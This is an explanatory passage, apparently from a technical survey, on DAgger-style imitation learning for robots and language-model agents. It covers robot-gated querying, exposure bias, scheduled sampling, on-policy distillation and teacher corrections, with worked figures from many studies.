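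How much effort this saves depends on how much effort an approval takes. On a real engine-assembly task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds and annotating one took 7.0. With robot movement and scene resets included, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds. When Luijkx and colleagues counted an approval as the same effort as an annotation, ASkDAgger kept its advantage only on the unfamiliar objects. When they also counted relabelling as the same effort, training on the familiar objects took more effort than with the other methods. The timings come from one 45-minute recording, and the study did not measure the mental effort of checking plans.

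### When the learner is confidently wrong

All these methods assume that there is some measurable sign when a policy is about to fail. There is good evidence that uncertainty is at least informative. In *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023), the learner finished each run, and the expert then labelled only the states with the highest variance. In a car-racing game, labelling the top 20% led to a successful lap in all five training runs, compared with two when a random 20% were labelled.

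But the members of an ensemble share training data and often a design, so they can make the same mistake. On the short road with the left-hand bend, suppose we train five copies of the crude learner, each on a random resample of the ten labels from the expert's first lap, eight of which were "straight". All five would usually go straight at every offset, so the car would miss the bend while the variance stayed at zero.

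Haridas and colleagues sometimes saw confident wrong predictions in their tests. These can start a cycle in which the program doesn't request a label, the learner fails, and the next policy fails in the same place because it lacks that label. When they started with no data, 30 of 50 rounds ended in similar failures, and they suspect this cycle was the cause. A classifier can also miss mistakes. Both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth, and three of SafeDAgger's eight, happened because the program didn't ask for help even though the learner disagreed strongly with the person.

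*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error from a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human expert stepped in, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. Later in training, the variance triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already handle.

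False alarms matter because most of a competent learner's decisions are right. In the digit test, catching 90% of the wrong answers also meant querying about 45% of the correct ones, averaged over training. At those rates, a learner that is right 95% of the time would make about 476 queries per thousand decisions, 431 of them unnecessary. It would still miss five mistakes.

Newer policies offer other measures of uncertainty. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists methods that use a diffusion policy's training loss or its denoising process. *WISER-RL* (2026) draws two plans from the same policy and measures how much they differ. The difference is zero if the policy always produces the same plan, even a wrong one, and it can be high when the policy has learned two equally good ways around an obstacle.

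Cai and colleagues replace uncertainty with a network trained to output −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the learner's action if it differs too much from the expert's. The program calls the expert when the output is high, so a learner that is consistently wrong still triggers calls. Training also raises the output for states that lead up to a mistake. They report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. However, the network first needs data from runs in which a human watches and decides when to step in, and it still has to generalise to unfamiliar states. *TubeDAgger* (2025) bases calls on reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system could get into.

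### Watching compared with waiting for a call

The clearest advantage of robot-gated methods is that they require less human attention. In the user study, people spent an average of 365 seconds operating robots with ThriftyDAgger and were otherwise free. With HG-DAgger they had to watch for the whole session, which lasted 793 seconds, partly because displaying three robots slowed the simulator. The other sessions lasted just over 600 seconds, so ThriftyDAgger would still save people a lot of time if the simulator ran at the same speed for both. Relying on a person to watch the robot also works less well when their attention lapses. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies distracted experts who step in late, a problem that earlier methods of learning from the timing of takeovers don't address.

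Training is still safer when a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene. All 83 training runs on the ring task succeeded with HG-DAgger, compared with 76 of 86 with ThriftyDAgger, 48 of 73 with SafeDAgger and 37 of 67 with LazyDAgger. In block stacking, 124 of 125 runs succeeded with HG-DAgger and 111 of 120 with ThriftyDAgger. A failed run did no harm in these simulations, but on a real road it might mean a crash. LazyDAgger also assumes that the robot can pause while the person takes control, which is reasonable for an arm holding a ring but not for a car at speed. Zhang and Cho trained a version of their classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw similar results, though someone busy with other work may need longer than a second to take the wheel.

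The number of takeovers depends more on the rule for triggering them than on whether the learner or the human applies it. On the ring task, SafeDAgger requested 2.7 times as many takeovers as people chose to make with HG-DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger requested about a third fewer than people made with HG-DAgger.

Label quality has been studied least. In both schemes the expert's actions take effect, so the robot responds to the expert's steering, unlike in plain DAgger. But a person who has just been called, unlike one who has been watching, has to work out how the robot got into trouble. The long takeovers of LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger give the person time to do this, but they also make the data more like ordinary demonstrations. A program can also time a call for its value as training data, and *TimelyDAgger* treats timing as a decision about where a corrective demonstration should begin.

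The expert can be another model instead of a person. In *WISER-RL*, a GPT model takes over when the robot's policy is uncertain and directs the robot through software tools. The program then stores the completed runs as training data.

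## Exposure bias in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. During training, however, the input comes from somebody else's text. The program shows the model the first $t-1$ tokens of a recorded text and trains it to predict token $t$, for every $t$ up to the length $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{data}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right].$$

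In *teacher forcing*, a language model trains only on correct prefixes (a prefix is the text so far). *Exposure bias* is the mismatch between this training and generation, when the model has to continue prefixes it wrote itself.

### Prefixes as states

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat text generation as imitation learning. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the prefix. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, so teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a log loss. Exposure bias is the distribution shift between the prefixes in the training data and those the model generates, and the $T^2\epsilon$ bound applies to it.

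The analogy with imitation learning in physical control tasks is imperfect, mostly in ways that make language models easier to train. The effect of each token is known in advance, because appending it to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. A program can therefore return to any prefix and try a different continuation, and a bad sentence generated during training does no damage.

A prefix can also have many acceptable continuations, such as "cold" or "mild" after "The weather today is", so a model that differs from the author hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Arora and colleagues therefore compare probabilities instead of counting disagreements. Their loss is the average of $\ln\left[o(w_t\mid w_{<t})/p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right]$, where the expert draws the token $w_t$ after the prefix $w_{<t}$, and $o$ and $p_\theta$ are the expert's and the model's probabilities. It is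 zero when the model gives every token the same probability as the expert does.

A writer can also correct a wrong statement in the next sentence, while some driving errors can't be reversed. Whether language models make such corrections is an empirical question.

One difference makes things harder: the authors of the training text aren't available to say how they would continue a model's half-finished sentence.

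### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to manage without such an expert by mixing the model's own words into the training prefixes. For each token, the program flips a weighted coin. With probability $\beta_i$ it adds the true token to the prefix, and otherwise it adds one drawn from the model. (The symbol matches DAgger's $\beta$, which has a similar role.) The probability falls during training, for example as

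$$\beta_i = \frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}},$$

where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ sets the speed. With $k = 1000$, $\beta_i$ is still above 0.99 after 2,000 steps, reaches 0.5 at about 6,900 and is 0.04 by 10,000.

Suppose the model is learning to describe photographs, and the recorded caption is "a man is riding a horse". After "a man", the model samples "riding" as the third word, which could lead to the good caption "a man riding a horse". The coin flip puts that word into the prefix. The program then trains the model to predict the fourth word of the recorded caption, which is also "riding", so the model learns to write "a man riding riding".

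The label was right for the prefix "a man is" but is wrong for "a man riding". DAgger would ask the expert to label the new prefix, and the expert would answer "a". Recorded labels were enough in the 2011 handwriting experiment because misreading one letter doesn't change what the next letter is. In a caption, however, the right next word depends on the words before it.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that more data doesn't fix this. Suppose the training texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. When the first word in the prefix comes from the model, it is unrelated to the recorded text that supplies the second. After "New", the target is then "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. With $\beta = 0$, the best the model can do is ignore the first word, so half its output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". With $\beta$ fixed at 0.5,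 it learns to write "York" after "New" with a probability of

$$\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta) = 0.75,$$

so a quarter of its output is still wrong.

Scheduled sampling nevertheless worked in the original experiments. On a standard set of photographs, it raised the captioning score (BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions) from 28.8 to 30.6, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing words with random ones from the dictionary gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from training with noise. A model trained only on its own words scored 11.2. Bengio and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of learning from an untrained model's output, but the mismatched labels probably contributed. Huszár suspects that the successful runs stopped before the flaw could take full effect.

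*Professor Forcing* (2016) proposes a different remedy for exposure bias. It describes scheduled sampling as closely related to SEARN and DAgger, and repeats Huszár's objection.

In some tasks, a program can compute the correct label after a mistake. Bengio and colleagues mention an earlier parsing method that recomputes the target after each of the parser's decisions. This is DAgger's solution, except that a calculation replaces the expert.

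### How much exposure bias matters

The size of the problem depends on the length of the text and on how much later tokens rely on earlier ones. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted that it was serious. They pointed out that the teacher-forcing loss is lowest when the model's distribution over whole texts equals that of the data, so a perfect model would have no exposure bias. The question is how much exposure bias affects an imperfect model.

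In the notation used for driving, He and colleagues measured $\epsilon'/\epsilon$, the model's error on its own prefixes divided by its error on correct ones. They used one language model as the expert and trained a smaller one on its text, so that they knew the right probabilities for any prefix. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 and didn't grow as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. When they shuffled the words of a correct prefix, the ratio rose to almost 1.9, but the model drifted back towards normal text as it kept writing, which they call *self-recovery*. In a separate test, people gave continuations of 60-word human and model prefixes almost equal ratings for quality, at 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5.

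Arora and colleagues found a larger effect. They had the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. The expert was a version of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The ratio was about 1.4 when the model sampled tokens from its predicted probabilities and 1.6 when it always chose the most likely token. The excess grew with length, so the total error grew faster than the text's length. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, correlated almost perfectly with $\epsilon$ but only weakly with $\epsilon'$, because it is computed on correct prefixes.

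The two results are compatible. Arora and colleagues studied much longer texts, and their log ratio has no upper limit, unlike the distances He and colleagues used, so a few very bad tokens can raise the average. Always choosing the most likely token also departs from the distribution the model learned, so training isn't the only cause of the 1.6. Even so, 1.6 is far below the worst-case ratio of 500 for 500 tokens.

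*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a popular argument that long outputs are bound to fail anyway. According to that argument, if each token is wrong with probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 tokens and $e = 0.001$. The paper objects that tokens differ in importance, and cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens, about 90 in 1,000, could ruin the text, the chance of success would be 91%.

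The argument also assumes that models never repair a mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning. A range of open-weight models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors.

Other tasks show much less recovery. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models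 with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was free of errors, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

Because the experiment changed only the history, it is good evidence that a model's mistakes cause further ones. But distribution shift may not be the whole explanation. In human writing, a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums, so even a perfect imitator of human text would do worse after errors. Improving such a model would require an expert that continues those prefixes correctly, which more text of the same kind wouldn't provide.

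Qwen3 models (a family of open models from Alibaba) that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this was because reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the prefix. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family could keep a simple counter going where the running total had failed.

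In theory, whether errors grow with sequence length depends on whether the model class contains the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning has no horizon penalty if it does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result and shows that if it doesn't, next-token training can end up with a squared distance from the expert's distribution about $T$ times that of the best model in the class, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the trained model's could be around 0.1 after 1,000 tokens. The same limit applies to any method that minimises a sum of losses over single tokens, including the losses used in DAgger-style training, so labelling the learner's own prefixes doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

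### On-policy distillation

Scheduled sampling failed to give correct labels because no expert was available for the model's own prefixes. A larger language model can fill that role. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert who answers queries, and cited DAgger as the precedent. In its purely on-policy form, the method works as follows:

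1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its probabilities $q_t$ for the next token at each position $t$.
3. The program compares these with the student's probabilities $p_t$ and adjusts the student to bring the two closer.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

In step 3 the program treats the response as fixed, so it does not account for how changing one token's probability changes which prefixes the student will reach later.

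Agarwal and colleagues tested several ways to measure the gap between $p_t$ and $q_t$. The usual choice today is the *reverse KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The *forward KL divergence* swaps $p_t$ and $q_t$. Take the prefix "a man riding" and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | "a" | "the" | "riding" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
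|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | | |
| Careless student | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

For the careless student, the reverse divergence is

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.70} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.29} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.01} \approx -0.17 - 0.07 + 1.02 = 0.78.$$

Almost all of it comes from "riding", which the student often writes and the teacher almost never would. The narrow student scores worse on forward KL because it too rarely writes "the", which the teacher would use fairly often. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly has to choose between these faults, and reverse KL favours leaving out some good continuations over writing bad ones.

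This reduces the variety of the student's outputs. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds forward KL at positions where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. On six sets of math problems, this raised the share of them that students solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size.

Thinking Machines uses a version that needs less computation because it looks only at the token the student wrote. If the careless student writes "riding", its penalty is $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.01 = 3.40$. If it writes "a" or "the", the penalty is −0.34 or −0.37, in effect a small reward. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these penalties average 0.78 again, so this version is correct on average but noisier.

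Reverse KL also fits naturally with training on the student's text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the identity behind this:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right].$$

The left side compares the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ on whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The right side adds up the token-level gaps on prefixes the student writes. With forward KL over whole responses, the same calculation averages over the teacher's prefixes, which is behaviour cloning.

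### How it differs from DAgger

On-policy distillation shares DAgger's basic loop but differs in most of the details:

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept | Every labelled state from every round | Usually only the latest batch of responses |
| Who acts | Expert or learner, chosen at each step | The student; some versions mix in batches of recorded text |
| Label | The expert's action | The teacher's probability for the student's token, or for many tokens |
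| Loss | Any supervised loss, such as squared error or log loss | Usually reverse KL |
| Access needed | The expert's action in any state | The teacher's token probabilities on the student's text |

The choice of loss depends on what the teacher returns. Reverse KL is infinite if the teacher gives zero probability to a token the student might write, so it can't use DAgger's labels, which give all the probability to the expert's choice. DAgger's log loss needs only that choice, so it would also work with a teacher that returns only text. DAgger's original proof doesn't directly apply to methods that discard old data, although gradient methods that keep no old data can have similar guarantees when the losses are convex.

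On-policy distillation also never trains the student on what comes after a correction. If the student writes "a man riding riding" and the teacher prefers "a" to the second "riding", the next label is still for the prefix "a man riding riding". In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let the teacher take over and continue the text. Others use this approach for multi-turn agents.

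The teacher's labels can be poor on bad prefixes too. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student answering a question about ice cubes in a frying pan treated the problem as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's signal generally becomes less reliable further into a response. A stronger teacher can also fail to help if its way of reasoning is too different from the student's.

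### Results

On-policy distillation is now a common stage in training. Li and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. Qwen3's developers compared it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

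Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. Training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts brought a student to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The company estimates that the same gain from teacher-written text alone would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this estimate extrapolates the earlier trend to two million prompts.

Both students had first learned from the teacher's text, and skipping that stage may hurt performance. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with only its basic training. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of math problems.

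| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| Distillation on fixed text | 33.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 25.8% |
| On-policy distillation with repair | 38.9% |
| The same, with seven responses per prompt | 39.1% |
| Branching, with repair | 44.4% |
| Teacher (8 billion parameters) | 64.6% |

Plain on-policy distillation did worse than ordinary distillation, largely because the student often kept generating text after its final answer. The teacher couldn't reliably correct this, since it may also assign high probability to more repetition when given repetitive text. An extra loss that directly trains the student to stop fixes the problem. With branching, the student also returns to as many as three points where it was uncertain or its predictions differed from the teacher's, and generates two new continuations from each. This produces up to seven responses per prompt. Sampling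 seven independent responses added almost nothing, so the gain came from where the student branched rather than from the amount of text.

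## Teacher corrections for language-model agents

On-policy distillation began with single responses, where a bad sentence affects only the text that follows. When the student is an agent, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out, it shapes both its own decisions and the external conditions that later decisions depend on. For example, if it edits the wrong file, the next test run fails for a new reason.

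The teachers in this section are also language models, which removes many of the practical problems of human takeovers. A model can take control at any turn, needs no time to react and can keep answering even when its last answer had no effect. It is still unclear how much of the run the teacher should control and how good its answers are in histories it would never have produced. The scores below come from comparisons of training methods for small open models, so they don't show what the best agents can do.

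### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far students drift from their expert in software repair. They collected 50 runs on ten bugs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from each of two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had already cloned from Claude's repairs. At each turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into 4,096 numbers. The distance between student and expert is then the Fréchet distance between two clouds of points,

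$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each cloud. It is zero when both match.

The distance dipped over the first ten turns, climbed steeply until about turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of Claude's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so longer histories alone don't cause the increase. But the distance doesn't distinguish mistakes from harmless differences. It would also grow between two competent programmers who fixed the same bug in different ways.

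Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, instead measured how far students disagreed with the teacher's token probabilities on household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld. Disagreement was greater at later turns. During on-policy distillation from a 30-billion-parameter teacher to students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, disagreement rose rather than fell, and the success rate dropped to almost zero. They leave open whether the student was failing to imitate the teacher or the teacher was itself unsure in unfamiliar histories. An unsure teacher would also give poor labels for DAgger. Their remedy, which starts training on short runs and gradually lengthens them, improved on plain on-policy distillation by up to 18 percentage points.

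### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues have the student start each run and the expert finish it. Their method, *on-policy expert corrections*, works as follows:

1. Draw a turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn.
3. Give the expert the whole history and let it finish the run. The program rewrites the prompts and tool calls in the expert's format, but doesn't tell the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
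4. Discard the run if the repaired code fails a test, if the student submitted its work before the handover, or if the run contains a loop (the same action three times in a row, or a file-reading command 20 or more times in a row).
5. Train the student on the expert's turns only, with the student's turns as context.

In one run, the bug was in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Users could tell it which files to ignore with a single string, but not with a list. The student, with 32 billion parameters, opened the right file early on, then reread it and two others in 50-line pieces until turn 29. Claude took over, read the remaining lines, found the check that rejected lists, wrote a script to reproduce the error and fixed it. A recording of Claude working alone would be unlikely to show what to do after 25 turns of aimless reading. (The run has more than 20 file views in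 a row, so a strict reading of step 4 would discard it, although Lauffer and colleagues present it as part of their training data.)

The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with descriptions and tests that people have checked. The larger student model had already learned from 2,000 of Claude's runs.

| Further training data | Problems solved |
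|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing loops | 36.4% |

The gap between 36.0% and 40.0% is 20 problems, which could be due to chance in a single evaluation. A comparison using less data showed a gap in the same direction, with the 1,922 runs in the third row leading to 23 more solved problems than 2,000 expert runs. Corrections alone did worse than the mixture in early experiments, so they seem to supplement demonstrations rather than replace them.

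As the last two rows show, imitating the student's part of the runs erased almost all of the gain, even though every run in the training data ended in a working repair. The loop filter removed fewer than 4% of the runs, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Lauffer and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter student on a different set of problems, SWE-bench Lite. Corrections raised its score from 13.3% to 17%, but without the loop filter it fell to 11%. An agent can fix some easy bugs despite repeating itself, so passing the tests is weak evidence that each turn was worth copying.

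The timing of the handover mattered less. Lauffer and colleagues split the corrected runs into three groups of 372, added the same number of expert runs to each, and trained a separate student on each set. The student trained on handovers at turns 0–6 scored 31%, compared with 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. The largest difference is eight problems, although later handovers should help more because they start from states that an expert is less likely to reach. The handovers also happened at random turns, regardless of where the student went wrong, whereas in a method called SCoRe the teacher corrects only the student's first error.

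It is also unclear whether the student learned the kind of recovery shown in the yamllint run. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the remaining failures. Among runs that ended without a submission, GPT-5 attributed 50% to loops after training on 3,000 expert runs, and 54% after training on the best mixture that included corrections.

The expert's turns here have an advantage over most DAgger labels because the environment carries them out. The program can therefore run the tests on the finished repair and drop the run if it fails. In DAgger, most labels are never carried out, so nobody finds out whether they would have worked. But the filter also biases the training data. If the student's mistakes leave even the expert unable to fix the bug, the program drops the run, and the student gets no advice about that situation.

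### A label at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the 2011 algorithm. Student and teacher alternate at random within a run:

1. At every turn, the teacher reads the history and writes the action it would take.
2. With probability $\beta_i$, the environment carries out the teacher's action. Otherwise the student writes an action, and the environment carries out that one.
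3. The program stores the history with the teacher's action in both cases.
4. After 512 runs, it drops those that never submitted a valid patch and trains the student on the rest.
5. It lowers $\beta_i$ and starts the next round with the updated student.

The student trains with the ordinary log loss on the tokens of the teacher's action, so the teacher can be a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable.

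The schedule for $\beta_i$ is the largest departure from DAgger. It starts at 1, falls to 0.8 and then to 0.6, and stays there for the last three of the five rounds, so the student writes only 28% of the turns. Even in the last round, the chance that the student writes any given five consecutive turns is 1%, so a stretch like the 29 turns in the yamllint run could not realistically occur. The data are mostly teacher runs with scattered student actions. This is close to DART, which added noise to demonstrations, except that the disturbances here are the student's actual mistakes.

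Li and colleagues also tried a variant named after AggreVaTe. The student acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finishes the run. Higher numbers become more likely as training goes on. The variant borrows only the handover from AggreVaTe and doesn't measure costs. Unlike in on-policy expert corrections, the teacher also labels the student's turns, and the whole process repeats with the updated student.

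The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. All methods used the same agent software, and the tests covered the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that ran on the researchers' system.

| Training method | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
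| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing beat on-policy distillation by 18 problems with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. Either gap alone could be luck, but a real difference is more likely because mixing did better at both sizes. Mixing also came first at both sizes on 100 held-out problems from the training collection, though by only one problem with the smaller student.

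The other baselines used less data. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning used the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests, while the mixing method collected 2,560 runs and dropped only those without a valid patch. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal numbers of effective training samples, on a subset of 100 problems. With 3,000 samples, the mixing method reached 20% and on-policy distillation reached 13%. With more data, mixing reached 26%, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

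Li and colleagues' explanation fits the early lead over on-policy distillation. A weak student working alone soon reaches histories from which it makes no useful progress, and the teacher ends up grading those. When the teacher controls most turns, the run keeps moving towards a repair.

They checked for distribution shift by letting the smaller student work alone on 100 tasks and measuring its reverse KL divergence from the teacher on the histories it reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. Under both of their methods, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. One would expect the rise if the fine-tuned student kept fitting the teacher's histories more closely while behaving worse on its own.

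Supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and mixing each raised the share of problems on which the student submitted a patch from 52% to about 98%, so much of the improvement from all three probably came from learning to finish. When Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge why submitted patches failed, it attributed 20.3% of the failures to syntax or execution errors after supervised fine-tuning, 17.6% after on-policy distillation and 15.9% after mixing. They also report that, among runs without a patch, loops were rarer with mixing than with on-policy distillation, but each method had only about ten such runs.

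### Short continuations from the current student

Letting the teacher finish every run is expensive, and corrections collected once go stale as the student learns. OLIVE (Online Interventional Distillation), the method that Wang and colleagues use to have a teacher continue a student's text, addresses both problems. For agents, it works like this:

1. The current student acts for a fixed number of turns, ten in environments with long tasks and five in the others.
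2. The teacher takes over for up to five turns, and the environment carries out its actions.
3. The program trains the student on the teacher's turns, with everything before them as context.
4. The updated student produces the openings for the next batch.

The program doesn't check whether the task succeeded, and usually it can't, because the run may stop before the end.

A run in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks, shows what the student learns from. The student had to find the longest-lived and shortest-lived of several animals outside a greenhouse. It tried to go outside, but the door was closed. It then tried to "open outside", which isn't something one can open, and looked around. It repeated these three steps until its ten turns were up. The teacher's first action was to open the door to the outside, and it finished the task four turns later.

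In the training example, this advice comes after ten wasted turns, although it would have been just as useful at turn 2. When the opening is fixed at ten turns, the teacher never labels any of them. HG-DAgger had a similar gap, since the human started labelling only after the mistake. The student has to generalise from the late correction to the earlier moment, and the results suggest that it often does.

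Wang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table shows average success over four attempts per task. The column for other variants gives the best result among three methods that either gradually lengthen the student's part of the run or mix in teacher turns on a schedule.

| Environment | Student before | On-policy distillation | Other variants | OLIVE | Teacher |
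|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft (crafting recipes) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI (moving through rooms) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 37.8% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

OLIVE outperformed plain on-policy distillation on every benchmark, but it beat the best variant only narrowly on ALFWorld and SearchQA and fell slightly behind it on BabyAI. ScienceWorld provides the clearest evidence for takeovers. When a student almost never succeeds, the teacher has almost nothing but failed runs to grade, whereas a takeover shows the student how to recover.

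However, the zero for on-policy distillation depends on that weak start. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on ScienceWorld with a different setup. The untrained student already succeeded 6.3% of the time, and on-policy distillation raised its success rate to 17.1%.

The number of opening turns the student took made no consistent difference. On ALFWorld, 10 turns gave 40.0%, 15 gave 35.6% and 20 gave 39.0%, all better than having the teacher start from the beginning.

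Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to have the student write new openings as it trains. On hard reasoning puzzles, they compared OLIVE with a version of on-policy expert corrections in which the initial student wrote all the openings. Both methods kept only correct answers. OLIVE produced the better student, which also lost less of its ability on general tests of mathematics, coding, science and following instructions.

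In a longer experiment on ScienceWorld, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which supplied text but no probabilities. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's runs worked better than OLIVE for the first two passes through the tasks, then stopped helping. OLIVE kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five passes. Part of that advantage may come from the new teacher continuations OLIVE got on every pass, while the other student trained on the same runs each time.

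### What is left of DAgger

| | DAgger | Expert corrections | Turn-level mixing | OLIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Expert and learner, later the learner alone | Student, then the teacher to the end | Teacher on at least 60% of turns | Student for 5 or 10 turns, then the teacher for up to 5 |
| Turns with a label | All | Those after the handover | All | Those after the handover |
| Student's part refreshed | Every round | No | Every round | With each update |
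| Old data | Kept | One fixed set | Dropped | Dropped |
| Runs discarded | None | Failed tests, loops | No valid patch | None |

None of the agent methods has DAgger's no-regret guarantee. Expert corrections use a single round of data collection, so there is no sequence of policies whose regret could shrink, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds. In turn-level mixing, the teacher's share never falls below 0.6, so the states in the data can differ so much from the student's own that the proof gives no useful bound on the student's performance when it acts alone.

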